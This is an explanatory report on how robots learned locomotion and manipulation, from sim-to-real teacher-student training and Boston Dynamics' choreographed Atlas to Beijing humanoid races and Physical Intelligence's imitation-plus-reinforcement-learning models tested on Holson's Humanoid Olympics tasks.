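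Rough ground added a problem that the actuator net could not solve, because a robot can't directly sense how slippery or soft the ground is. Researchers addressed this by training two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning in the simulator, where it can receive the exact shape of the ground, its friction and the forces on each foot. This privileged information makes learning easier. The student then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only what the physical robot can sense, usually including a short history of its movements. If a foot has just slid further than expected, that history contains evidence that the ground is slippery, and the student can learn to respond as the teacher would.

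Berkeley's robot had learned to screw on bottle caps in a similar way, with simple controllers as the teachers. Tang and colleagues report that researchers also use privileged information to train hands to turn objects. The method can therefore be used for hands as well as legs, but the simulator has to include the facts relevant to the task, and it may not include them for a task such as handling a crumpled shirt.

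Researchers also made walking policies more robust by using domain randomization and by usually starting training on easy ground, then making it harder as the policy improved. Irpan's suggestion that harder environments might help learning proved right for walking. In simulated tests of walking and grasping, Ibarz and colleagues found that two leading algorithms failed when the delay between sensing and acting increased. Adding the robot's recent observations and actions to the policy's input largely solved this.

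Tang and colleagues report that ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all announced that they used deep reinforcement learning in their four-legged robots, for industrial inspection, deliveries and rescue work. Six years earlier, Irpan had used Boston Dynamics as his example of a company that did not use it. The evidence comes from the companies and does not show how much the method improved their sales. Still, walking is easier to sell as a single skill than most kinds of handling. A robot that can walk through a factory with a camera can inspect it without touching anything.

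### How far each skill had got by 2024

Tang and colleagues, who grade published work from level 0 to level 5, found manipulation generally less mature than locomotion. Both varied a great deal:

| Skill | Progress by 2024 | What helped or hindered it |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on four legs | Companies reported using it in products, which is level 5 | Stable bodies, good simulators and cheap robots |
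| Walking on two legs | Tests indoors and outdoors, with a more limited range of skills | Frequent falls and expensive robots |
| Grasping | Reported use in systems that pick customers' orders, also level 5 | Success is easy to define |
| Assembly | Notable results but no widespread industrial use | Known parts, but a need for great precision |
| Open-ended pick-and-place | No general ability to handle new objects in unprepared places | Too many objects and tasks to list in advance |

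Many commercial grasping systems use open-loop control and treat grasping as a single decision, which removes the need to learn a sequence of actions. They therefore use only part of what reinforcement learning offers. Closed-loop grasping, like that learned by QT-Opt, had not had the same commercial success. Grasping got further than other handling skills, but in a form that engineers had simplified until it needed little trial and error over time.

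Assembly is easier to prepare for than housework because a factory knows which parts it uses. In one large study that Tang and colleagues cite, learned policies handled disturbances better than systems set up by professional installers. Human demonstrations often helped with such tasks. But factories had not widely adopted learned policies by 2024, and most experiments started with the part already in the gripper.

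Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are partly subjective. The grades also ignore how difficult a task is, so a walking robot and a grasping robot can both be at level 5 without doing equally demanding work. Their main explanation for the pattern, which they repeated in a shorter version of the survey published in 2025, is that the physics of moving over ground is relatively stable and easy to simulate.

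Success in locomotion was uneven. Commercial robots still relied mostly on conventional software to choose routes and avoid obstacles. Two-legged robots lagged behind four-legged ones, although researchers trained both with many of the same techniques. A small error can make a two-legged robot fall, while a four-legged one has more chance to recover. The amount of error a task tolerates therefore matters, as well as whether the task involves legs or hands.

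### Other possible explanations

The learning algorithms were similar, so walking must have done better mainly because of differences in the tasks and in what researchers could provide for training. OpenAI trained its robot hand with proximal policy optimization, and Tang and colleagues report that the most mature four-legged walking mostly used algorithms of the same type. A better algorithm might have helped both, and perhaps handling more, since it required more learning.

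Poor hands and sensors are a more plausible cause. A two-fingered gripper cannot easily button a shirt, and few robots had anything like human touch. Yet QT-Opt grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time with such a gripper and one camera, a set-up that Ibarz and colleagues call rudimentary. In another experiment they describe, people guided a robot by teleoperation through tasks with tools. From these examples and its own practice, the robot learned to sweep rubbish into a dustpan and to pull distant objects closer with a hook. Ibarz and colleagues say that it would have been extremely difficult for the robot to discover such behaviour automatically. The arm could therefore do more than trial and error alone was likely to find.

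These experiments do not settle what robots need for delicate work. Better touch sensors might have made a large difference, but OpenAI's hand already had touch sensors, and the team did not use them because it could not simulate their readings well enough. Adding sensors would not have been sufficient for a method that depended on simulation.

In the best-known projects, handling seems to have had at least as much money as walking. ANYmal's policies trained on a single personal computer, while OpenAI used 920 large machines for months and Alphabet ran a fleet of more than 100 robots. Cheap hardware did help walking. Tang and colleagues say that low-cost four-legged robots encouraged research and led to shared software, whereas the price of two-legged robots limited testing. But industrial arms had been on sale for decades, so a lack of machines is a weaker explanation for slow progress in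 handling. Google's robots were still getting better with practice, so more spending would probably have improved the results, though nobody knows by how much.

A shortage of data explains more. Ibarz and colleagues point out that QT-Opt's half-million grasps are comparable in number to the million or so labelled pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training networks to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. By that standard, reinforcement learning did not need an especially large amount of data. But ImageNet's makers could collect existing photographs, whereas Google had to run robots for every grasp, and all those grasps taught only one skill.

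Having a lot of data was not enough by itself, since OpenAI had 13,000 years of simulated practice. OpenAI had varied the simulated physics widely, but the hand practised with only one kind of object and one task. Adding more objects and tasks takes people's time as well as computing power. Differences within manipulation support this explanation. Grasping, assembly and turning objects in the hand all involve difficult contact, but they progressed further than open-ended pick-and-place, which Tang and colleagues attribute to researchers being able to list the tasks in advance. The comparison isn't a clean test, because these tasks also tend to be shorter and their rewards easier to write. A robot labourer would face all of these difficulties at once, and solving any one of them would probably not have been enough.

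## Dancing and running robots and what they show, 2017–2026

Most people outside robotics watched videos and live shows of robots rather than reading papers about grasping or walking. The best-known videos and shows featured robots moving their own bodies. In November 2017, a month after DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas doing a backflip. The company's published research relied mostly on conventional control, as Irpan pointed out a few months later, but a viewer could easily have assumed that Atlas had learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero had.

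### How Boston Dynamics made its robots dance

At the end of December 2020, Boston Dynamics posted its most popular video yet. Two Atlas robots danced to the 1962 hit "Do You Love Me?" with the four-legged Spot and a wheeled robot called Handle. The video had nearly 24 million views after a week, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Boston Dynamics Taught Its Robots to Dance*. The movements were so smooth that the staff of a car website debated whether part of the video was computer-generated, according to The Drive's *Great, Now Boston Dynamics' Eerie Humanoid Robots Can Dance Better Than Us*.

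The robots really performed the dance. The Star's *Behind those dancing robots, scientists had to bust a move* (2021) reports that the video, less than three minutes long, took almost a year and a half of choreography, simulation, programming and upgrades. In Dance Magazine's *Meet the Choreographer Behind Those Dancing Robots*, Monica Thomas says she worked out the robots' parts on her own body and then hired dancers to learn them. She also tried to plan Handle's part on a hoverboard, but this mostly made her nauseous.

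The engineers then had to find versions of the moves that Atlas was strong and fast enough to perform. Aaron Saunders, the company's vice-president of engineering, told IEEE Spectrum that when the dancers demonstrated a move, the engineers would reply "that would be easy", "that would be hard" or "that scares me". The engineers tried each idea in simulation and changed it until the choreographer was happy and the robot could do it. They also gave Atlas more powerful hardware.

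This work produced a plan for how the whole body should move. A robot that only replayed the plan would soon fall over, because a foot might land slightly early or slip. Atlas therefore used model predictive control. Many times a second, its software uses equations describing the robot's body to predict how it will move over the next moment. It calculates the forces that should keep the robot balanced and close to the plan, applies the first of them, measures the result and calculates again. Engineers write the equations, and the robot doesn't need to practise for a reward.

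Deep reinforcement learning played no part in Atlas's dance. "Atlas is not using a learning controller right now," Saunders said, though he expected it would one day. He explained that his team already knew how to get high performance from conventional methods and had not reached the limits of those methods. By 2024, the company had announced that it used deep reinforcement learning in its four-legged robots.

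Other viewers gave the software too little credit. Smithsonian magazine's *Boston Dynamics Robots Show Their Sweet Moves* said that people had to write code for each sway, swivel and squat. Saunders said the dance was not hand-coded. His team had built general software that turned a described movement into one Atlas could perform. This software was probably worth more to the company than the dance, and by the end the team could use it to produce a new ballet move in a day.

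### Tesla's dancer and bartenders

Tesla announced a humanoid robot, later called Optimus, in August 2021. It had no robot to show, so a person in a robot costume danced on stage. The dance was openly a joke and provided no evidence about robots.

At a Tesla event in October 2024, several Optimus robots served drinks to guests, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promised that they would "walk among you". The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) says it is pretty clear that people were controlling the robots remotely. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* says later reports showed that Optimus still depended on human involvement.

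A robot that can hand someone a drink while a person steers it has an arm, hand and balance good enough for that job, but it still needs a policy that can decide on the movements. Understanding AI also concludes that Tesla's hardware was capable of serving drinks and its software wasn't. Buttoning a shirt might still require better hands, but better hands alone would not have let Optimus tend bar without an operator.

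### Learning to follow a recorded movement

In 2025, the Chinese company Unitree put its humanoid robots on China's Spring Festival Gala, a Lunar New Year television show, where they walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. In February 2026, its robots performed a martial arts routine alongside people, with spins, jumps and backflips. According to Understanding AI, nobody was teleoperating them. The robots had probably learned much of the routine through motion tracking, in which a robot uses reinforcement learning to reproduce a recorded movement.

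First, a person performs the movement while cameras, or sensors on a suit, record the positions of their limbs, perhaps 50 times a second. Software can also estimate these positions from ordinary video, though less accurately.

The recorded motion then has to be adapted to the robot, which may have shorter legs, a heavier chest and fewer joints in its spine, a step engineers call retargeting. For each moment in the recording, software looks for a robot pose that puts the hands, feet and torso in roughly corresponding places. The poses must also stay within the limits of the joints and keep the feet from sinking into the floor or sliding across it. Retargeting produces a sequence of poses, but not the motor commands that would move the robot from one pose to the next without a fall.

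The robot finds those commands by trial and error in a simulator. The policy receives the robot's current state and the next part of the recording, and it earns a reward at every step for staying close to the recorded pose. For a single joint, a typical reward is:

r = exp(−e² / σ²)

Here e is the difference between the robot's joint angle and the recorded one, and σ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. If σ is 15 degrees, an error of 5 degrees gives a reward of about 0.89, an error of 15 degrees gives 0.37 and an error of 30 degrees gives 0.02. The full reward combines similar terms for all the joints, the torso and the speed of movement. Designers usually subtract a penalty for jerky motor commands, which could damage a physical robot.

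A backflip would still be hard to learn if every attempt began with the take-off, because the robot would seldom reach a good position for landing. Researchers therefore often start attempts at random points in the recording, so the simulated robot can begin in mid-air and practise only the landing. The simulator ends an attempt early if the robot falls or strays too far from the recording, which saves computing time.

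The last step is to transfer the policy to a physical robot. Engineers prepare for this with domain randomization, as OpenAI did for its robot hand.

Motion tracking avoids several of the difficulties that held back robot arms. The robot gets feedback at every step, so it doesn't have to discover a complete backflip by chance. Engineers can use the same reward formula for each dance and change only the recording. The robot can't copy actions from the recording, as it would in imitation learning, because a recording of a person contains no motor commands for a robot.

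Unlike the videos of 2017 and 2020, the later shows provide evidence for deep reinforcement learning. But that evidence comes from the kind of task the method had already succeeded at with walking robots.

### The races in Beijing

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Only 6 of the 21 robots finished, and the fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. The second race, on 19 April 2026, attracted more than 100 teams. Lightning, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds the month before. The fastest man in Beijing that day took 1 hour, 7 minutes and 47 seconds on a parallel track.

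Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished ahead of Lightning in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), so its adjusted time was about 57 minutes and 59 seconds. It would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win. Lightning, the winner, steered itself, as did the Honor robots in second and third place.

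Most of the other entrants had human drivers. CGTN and Mint (2026) both put the share of autonomous entrants at about 40%, while The Nation (Thailand)'s *China's humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026) says that nearly half ran on their own. A remote-controlled robot still has to balance itself, because no person could send corrections to each joint fast enough. The driver mainly chooses where it goes.

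The winner, Lightning, also needed help. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that it hit a barricade and fell near the end, and that people helped it back up. The rules allowed this, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Other robots also crashed, and one made by Unitree left on a stretcher. CBS News (2026) reports that a few stumbled or veered off course. Lightning ran the half-marathon faster than any person has, but on a course with barriers and with staff to pick it up. A warehouse robot that needed the same help once an hour would have to work near someone who could lift it.

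Progress over short distances was just as quick. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, which began on 22 August, 666 teams from 16 countries entered 2,056 robots. Before the final, the state newspaper Global Times reported that Tiangong Ultra had run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds (*Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'*, 2026). The fastest robot at the previous year's games had taken more than 20 seconds, and Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds.

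### The makers' case

The companies argue that these performances help them build better robots. Saunders told IEEE Spectrum that agility, balance and perception are fundamental to many uses of robots, and that repeating violent movements for days reveals weak hardware. He credited earlier projects that had seemed just "weird and fun" with making Spot sturdy enough to dance all day with almost no maintenance. Atlas still broke from time to time. He compared Spot to a car and Atlas to a helicopter, which needs a lot of maintenance for each hour of flight. An engineer in Boston Dynamics' *In Step with Spot* also says the robot's abilities improve with every new video.

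PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) reports a narrower claim from Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi, who told reporters that Lightning's liquid cooling and structural reliability could be useful in industry. Motors that run hard for 50 minutes without overheating would probably also last longer in a robot that carries boxes. The races support this claim, because the winning time fell by more than two-thirds in a year, which required better hardware or control, and probably both.

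The benefit to robot labour is less certain. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University quoted in Smithsonian magazine, thought the result reflected Chinese manufacturing of robot hardware more than a major scientific advance. He said the harder question was how running would translate into productivity and profit. Saunders was following research on how objects slide and how ropes bend, because he expected this kind of manipulation to lead to robots that could both move around and handle things.

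As Moravec had argued, the skills robots lack are ones that people find too easy to notice, such as picking up a can. BGR repeats a remark by one competitor in Beijing that robots had the body of Mike Tyson but still lacked a brain like Stephen Hawking's. The comparison is misleading because an ability in theoretical physics wouldn't help a robot with these everyday tasks.

### Why a dance says little about packing boxes

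Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A stage stays in place, keeps its shape and behaves much the same under every step, so engineers can simulate it once and reuse the simulation for every dance. The floor does still push back on the robot's feet, and a slippery patch can cause a fall.

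A robot that packs boxes changes the things it touches. When it picks them up, a pillow squashes, the crisps in a bag may break and a glass of water may spill. The load also changes the robot's balance, by an amount that may be unknown until the lift.

A more basic difference is that the movement is the goal of a dance, so a robot that reproduces it has succeeded, whereas the movement in packing a box is only a means of getting an object into it. Suppose engineers record a person putting a mug into a box and train a robot to track the recording. If the mug is then placed 10 centimetres to the left of its original position, the robot can reproduce every pose perfectly, miss the mug and still collect almost the full tracking reward.

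The engineers could add the mug's position to the reward, so that the robot would have to move the mug to earn it. But they would then have to simulate the mug's shape, weight and friction, and do the same for the next object. They would also have to train the robot with the mug in many places. This would bring back most of the work that motion tracking had avoided.

Errors also matter more in manual work than in dancing. An audience won't notice if a dancing robot's hand is 3 centimetres too high, but the same error can knock over a glass. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". He said that robots can do acrobatics that hardly anyone can, but that picking up a Coke can is very difficult for them.

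### From performance to assumed competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had already described this mistake in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He returned to it in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), where he argued that people see a machine perform a task and assume it has the general competence of a person who can do that task.

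His example was a computer that correctly labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who gave that label could also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible, but the labelling programs of 2017 could not. Newer systems can answer such questions easily, so the example has dated, but the argument about robots has held up better.

The assumption usually holds for people. Anyone who can do a backflip can almost certainly pick up a can, because nearly everyone learns to pick things up as a small child. A robot, however, can learn to do a backflip without first learning to pick things up. A policy trained only to do a backflip contains no information about how to hold a can.

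People are more easily drawn into this mistake when a robot has a human shape. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that when people see a humanoid dance or run, they unconsciously credit it with other skills, such as climbing and throwing. Nobody assumes that a car can climb a ladder just because it is faster than a person. Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, said in the same article that businesses tend to expect humanoids to be ready for work immediately, like a new employee.

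It is hard to measure how much the shows changed people's beliefs. Millions of views show interest, but a person can enjoy a dancing robot without expecting it to take anyone's job. Brooks offers some evidence about investors in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), where he recalls investors asking why his company was bothering with wheeled warehouse robots when "everyone knows" that humanoids would take over most human jobs in two years. He was competing with humanoid companies for the same money, so he is not a neutral witness, and he doesn't say where the investors got the idea.

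Brooks also suggested a check on forecasts about jobs. In an extract from his 2017 essay in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he asked how many robots were already working in one supposedly doomed kind of manual job, and how many realistic demonstrations there had been. His answer to both was zero. The check is more useful for forecasts about the next few years than the next few decades, because every new use of robots starts from zero.

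Bad performances can mislead people too. A humanoid beat the human record in 2026, but anyone who had watched most of the robots fail to finish in April 2025 might reasonably have concluded that humanoids were hopeless runners. It is hard to judge how fast robots are improving from a single performance. The Beijing races are more informative because robots covered the same distance in successive years.

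### How to read a robot video

At a summit in Japan in 2014, a humanoid robot kicked a football to Barack Obama, who kicked it back and then asked his hosts whether the robot was autonomous or remotely controlled. Brooks, who told the story on his blog in August 2017, wrote that such robots usually had a team of about six operators off stage. When he appeared alongside such robots, people warned him not to touch the staircases and other props, because moving one even slightly could make the robot fail.

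A robot may also be called "autonomous" even if people helped it. Lightning found its own way round the course, but people got it back on its feet, so it helps to ask both who chooses a robot's movements and what happens after a mistake.

Playback speed is easier to check, since many makers print it in a corner of the video. At eight times normal speed, a robot that takes two minutes to fold a shirt appears to do it in 15 seconds. A person walking past in the background can also reveal the speed.

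The number of takes matters even more, and videos seldom show it. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes. OpenAI's video of its robot hand turning a block, for example, showed a far better run than the median trial. A continuous shot, like the first two minutes of the 2020 dance, rules out splicing the good parts of several takes together but doesn't show how many takes came before. Saunders said that his robots could repeat the dance quite reliably and that the company tried not to show "a snippet of something that we did once". He also acknowledged that the robots sometimes fell.

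Boston Dynamics has shown some of its robots' failures, including falls in a companion to its January 2023 video of Atlas helping at a mock construction site. Touretzky (2023), in *"Behind the scenes" look at how Boston Dynamics taught Atlas*, described the robot's actions as highly scripted and carefully practised, but still considered them a significant advance. These judgements are compatible because a scripted performance can show that a robot is physically capable of a movement without showing that it could choose that movement.

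Viewers also need to know whether the robot had practised with the same objects in the same place. Brooks warns that videos of humanlike hands doing one task are little evidence of how they would do at others. A video would be more convincing if a visitor brought an object the robot had never handled and put it down anywhere within reach.

Brooks observes that the makers of full-size humanoids seldom show anyone close to a walking robot without a large table in between. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has about eight times the mass, so it can hit someone much harder when it falls. He advises staying at least 3 metres away, which would be difficult if the robot worked in a home kitchen.

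## The turn to learning from human examples, and the return of reinforcement learning, 2021–2026

While humanoid robots were learning to dance by trial and error, most research on handling objects was moving to imitation learning, in which a person steers a robot through a task and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Imitation learning has become the dominant way to train robots for a wide range of handling tasks, according to *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning came back in a smaller role, improving policies that could already do a task some of the time.

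### Copying people

The recordings usually come from teleoperation. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes two common set-ups in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. In one, the operator moves a robot arm by hand and an identical arm copies it. In the other, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset, as Abbeel's start-up had planned in 2017. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and the network learns which actions go with which camera images.

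Learning from human examples doesn't require anyone to write a reward or wait for a lucky first success. It doesn't require simulating cloth either, because the recordings are made with a real towel. Holson lists towels, which can bunch up in countless ways, among the things robots have learned to handle this way.

Methods for learning from human examples improved a good deal around 2023. ALOHA, a two-armed teleoperation system from that year, became known for a policy that outputs a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. Because the policy makes fewer separate decisions, small errors have fewer chances to build up.

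Diffusion policies handled the variation in how people do the same task. If half of the recordings show the gripper passing a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average of these movements will steer the gripper into the cup. A diffusion policy instead starts from random numbers and refines them, step by step, into one complete movement that passes the cup on one side or the other.

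Google DeepMind's RT-2, also from 2023, was an early vision-language-action model, a large network pretrained on images and text that outputs robot movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson explains that such a network already contains information about what a teapot is, and that people fill teapots with water, before it learns to move one. Zaremba had complained, when explaining why OpenAI left robotics, that the field had no large store of existing data, and pretraining filled part of that gap.

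### From camera image to motor command

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company whose founders include Sergey Levine and Karol Hausman, announced its first vision-language-action model, π0, in October 2024. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a successor, π0.6, which they used to control two arms, each with six joints and a two-fingered gripper.

Suppose someone tells the robot, "make me an espresso". Google's Gemma 3, a pretrained network with about 4 billion adjustable numbers, processes this instruction together with images from one camera between the arms and one on each wrist, and the current positions of the robot's joints and grippers. It first outputs a short text naming the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup".

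A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the movement in chunks of 50 actions, each chunk enough for one second. Each action has 14 numbers, one for each of the twelve joints and two grippers.

The action expert produces them by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the software mixes a recorded action, a, with random noise, ω:

x = ηa + (1 − η)ω

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the real action in the mixture. The network receives x and learns to predict the action minus the noise. For example, if the recorded angle of a joint is 30 degrees, the noise is 10 and η is 0.5, then x is 20, and the correct prediction is 30 − 10 = 20 degrees. When the robot is working, it has no recorded action, so the network starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts until it arrives at a plausible chunk.

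The arms receive these commands 50 times a second. According to Xu and colleagues, the robot typically carries out only the first part of a chunk, perhaps 20 actions, before it takes new images and calculates a new chunk. This is closed-loop control, but the robot responds to new images every 0.4 seconds rather than at every action.

Amin and colleagues pretrained their model on tens of thousands of hours of human examples from many tasks and kinds of robot. They then trained it further on human examples of each task they tested.

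### Why copying drifts

Human examples mostly show a task going well. An operator keeps a full cup upright, so the recordings contain few images of a tilted one. If the policy tilts the cup slightly, it receives an image unlike most of its training data, and its next action is more likely to be wrong and may tilt the cup further.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step in a familiar situation. If it always recovered at once, it would get one step wrong on average. If the first mistake instead left it in an unfamiliar situation where every later action was wrong, it would get about 37 steps wrong on average.

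The standard remedy, which researchers call DAgger, is to let the policy run and have a person take over when it goes wrong. This produces examples of recovery from the mistakes the policy actually makes. Amin and colleagues found such corrections useful for large mistakes but not sufficient. Taking over disrupts the movement, even experts do it inconsistently, and the corrections do little to make the robot faster. A policy that only copies people also cannot discover a better technique than theirs.

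### Reinforcement learning as a finishing stage

Amin and colleagues therefore let the robot practise. In their method, RECAP, the robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. A separate network learns to predict the return from each situation, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

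Suppose this network predicts that a half-folded shirt needs another 60 seconds, and two seconds later it predicts 55. The predicted time remaining has fallen by five seconds in only two, so the robot is three seconds ahead of the first prediction. This gain is called the advantage.

The software then labels each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold. It always labels human corrections positive. The model learns to imitate all the actions, along with their labels. When the robot is working, its instructions always include "Advantage: positive", so it reproduces the kind of action that went better than expected.

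This method largely avoids the exploration problem that had held back earlier robot arms, because a policy that has learned from people already succeeds some of the time. For T-shirts and shorts, each of the two rounds of practice took 300 attempts, whereas QT-Opt had needed 580,000 to learn grasping. This comparison understates the data the newer method needed, because it also relied on tens of thousands of hours of earlier recordings, though those recordings are used for many tasks.

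The table compares the robots' performance before and after the model practised. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Change in throughput | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Up by half | Above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | More than doubled | Below 90% |
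| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than doubled | Above 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | Doubled after two rounds | About 90% for folding and labelling |

Failures fell by about half on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks. Box assembly needed more data, and its throughput fell after the first round and then rose. In another test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which it had often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The team also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

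Amin and colleagues tried a version of proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that had trained OpenAI's hand, on the same T-shirt data, and it did much worse. They acknowledge that their own system still needs people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. At a 90% success rate, one box in ten also needs attention, although halving the failures would save a good deal of a supervisor's time.

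#### Practising the hardest few seconds

The strongest result for reinforcement learning in 2026 came from Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, who narrowed practice to the part of each task that required the most precision. They left the large model unchanged and trained a much smaller network for that part. In one task, the large model picked up an electric screwdriver and brought it to a small screw, and then the smaller network took over.

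Billions of numbers are too many to retrain in an afternoon. The team therefore compressed the large model's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". Two small networks used this list. One, the critic, estimated the Q-value of a chunk of actions. The other, the actor, adjusted the chunk that the large model proposed. Training adjusted the actor to make this quantity as small as possible:

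−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the current situation, ã is the proposed chunk and a is the adjusted one. The first term favours chunks with a high expected return. The second penalises moving away from the proposal, and β sets the size of the penalty. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change the team tried, because the robot then had to search through every possible movement.

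The team recorded between one and ten hours of human examples for each task, and the robot then practised 400 to 1,000 times. This came to between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets and other delays. The success rate for driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%. The large model could already plug in a charger and an Ethernet cable fairly reliably, and practice made the critical part of both tasks about three times as fast.

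Half of the robot's Ethernet insertions were faster than every human example. The large model had often touched the socket, backed away and tried again. After practice, the robot pushed the connector in with one smooth movement and, if it caught, kept pressing and wiggled it, which nobody had demonstrated. When the team instead trained the large model on human corrections, it was about as successful but much slower. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve on the operators' technique.

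A robot that fails at a third of its screws would still be of little use on an assembly line. During training, a person also had to decide when the small network should take over and whether each attempt had succeeded. When the robot did the screw and zip-tie tasks from the beginning, errors in picking things up and positioning them lowered the success rates, although practice still helped.

#### Putting the practice back into the general model

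A month later, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) reported in *π0.7* that a single general model, without extra training for each task, could match specialist models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as making espresso. But the general model's training data included recordings of robots that had already practised through reinforcement learning, along with failed attempts, so the result does not show that the method had become unnecessary.

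To keep the model from copying the failures, the team labelled the recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. They could then instruct the robot to work quickly, to a high quality and without mistakes, much as the earlier robot had been instructed to take actions with a positive advantage.

The model also folded T-shirts with a robot for which the training data contained no laundry. Ai and colleagues say it did as well as expert operators making their first attempts with that robot. With spoken coaching, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance that Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes as new to the model. The company ran these tests itself, but they suggest that a robot can reuse parts of what it has learned, which earlier robot arms could hardly do.

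### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

Companies usually choose the tasks in their own tests. In September 2025 Holson, then a colleague of Rodney Brooks at the robot company Robust.AI, published a list of 15 tasks for anyone to try. The World Humanoid Robot Games had disappointed him because he thought people wanted robots to do chores rather than box.

The tasks came in five groups, each with a bronze, silver and gold medal. They included opening doors, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. A robot had to work autonomously in an uncut video at normal speed, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. Holson chose tasks that he thought would require new techniques. He expected the hardest to be solved in a year or a year and a half, except for hanging up a dress shirt, which he expected to take 3 to 10 years.

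Physical Intelligence announced on 22 December 2025 that it had done ten of the tasks. Scientific American counts eleven, apparently because it includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool. The rules forbade tools, and Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) does not claim that task. Other teams won the medals for opening a door with a round knob and rolling matched socks. Holson told Scientific American that it was "wild" to see almost all the tasks done in three months.

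The company had further trained a model based on π0.6 for each task, mostly with less than nine hours of human examples. The sock task took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. The models succeeded 52% of the time on average. Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model, one without the earlier robot data, on the same tasks, and it never succeeded at any of them.

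Understanding AI reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. If a person can make 60 sandwiches an hour, a robot that takes four times as long can make 15 attempts. If 52% of them succeed, it produces about eight sandwiches, or 13% of the person's output. If it takes ten times as long, it makes six attempts and produces about three sandwiches, or 5%.

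This estimate is rough, because the 52% is an average over different tasks and the calculation assumes that failures take as long as successes. A robot that dropped the knife early and started again would do better than the estimate, while one that left peanut butter on the floor would do worse and someone would have to clean up. If somebody was there to reset the task, a robot could also work all day and night, and would then produce between 16% and 39% of what a person produces in an eight-hour shift.

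Physical Intelligence had not tried to maximise performance and did not use reinforcement learning to improve these policies, so better results were probably possible. If practice doubled throughput, as it roughly did for espresso, the robots would reach 10% to 26% of a person's hourly output. They were still far from replacing a worker at the same tasks.

#### The second list

In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, making a bed, opening a granola bar and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. Another is to clean up a ketchup spill without leaving any residue, a condition added because some readers suspected that the earlier robots had moved a sponge around without cleaning much. Holson likened robots' dexterity at this point to a three-year-old's and their patience to a computer's.

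By about the start of September 2026, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of these tasks. This is only weak evidence that the tasks are beyond current robots, since companies may have preferred tasks that customers pay for. Still, robots had completed the first list within four months, while no solution to any task on the second had been announced after more than seven.

A few tasks from the first list were also still open in January. Nobody had claimed the medals for one of the self-closing doors, the dress shirt or the orange, and Physical Intelligence's robot had picked its key up from a table instead of receiving it in its gripper and turning it within the gripper. In April, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange without tools, 35% faster than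 Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool. The report mentions no independent check.

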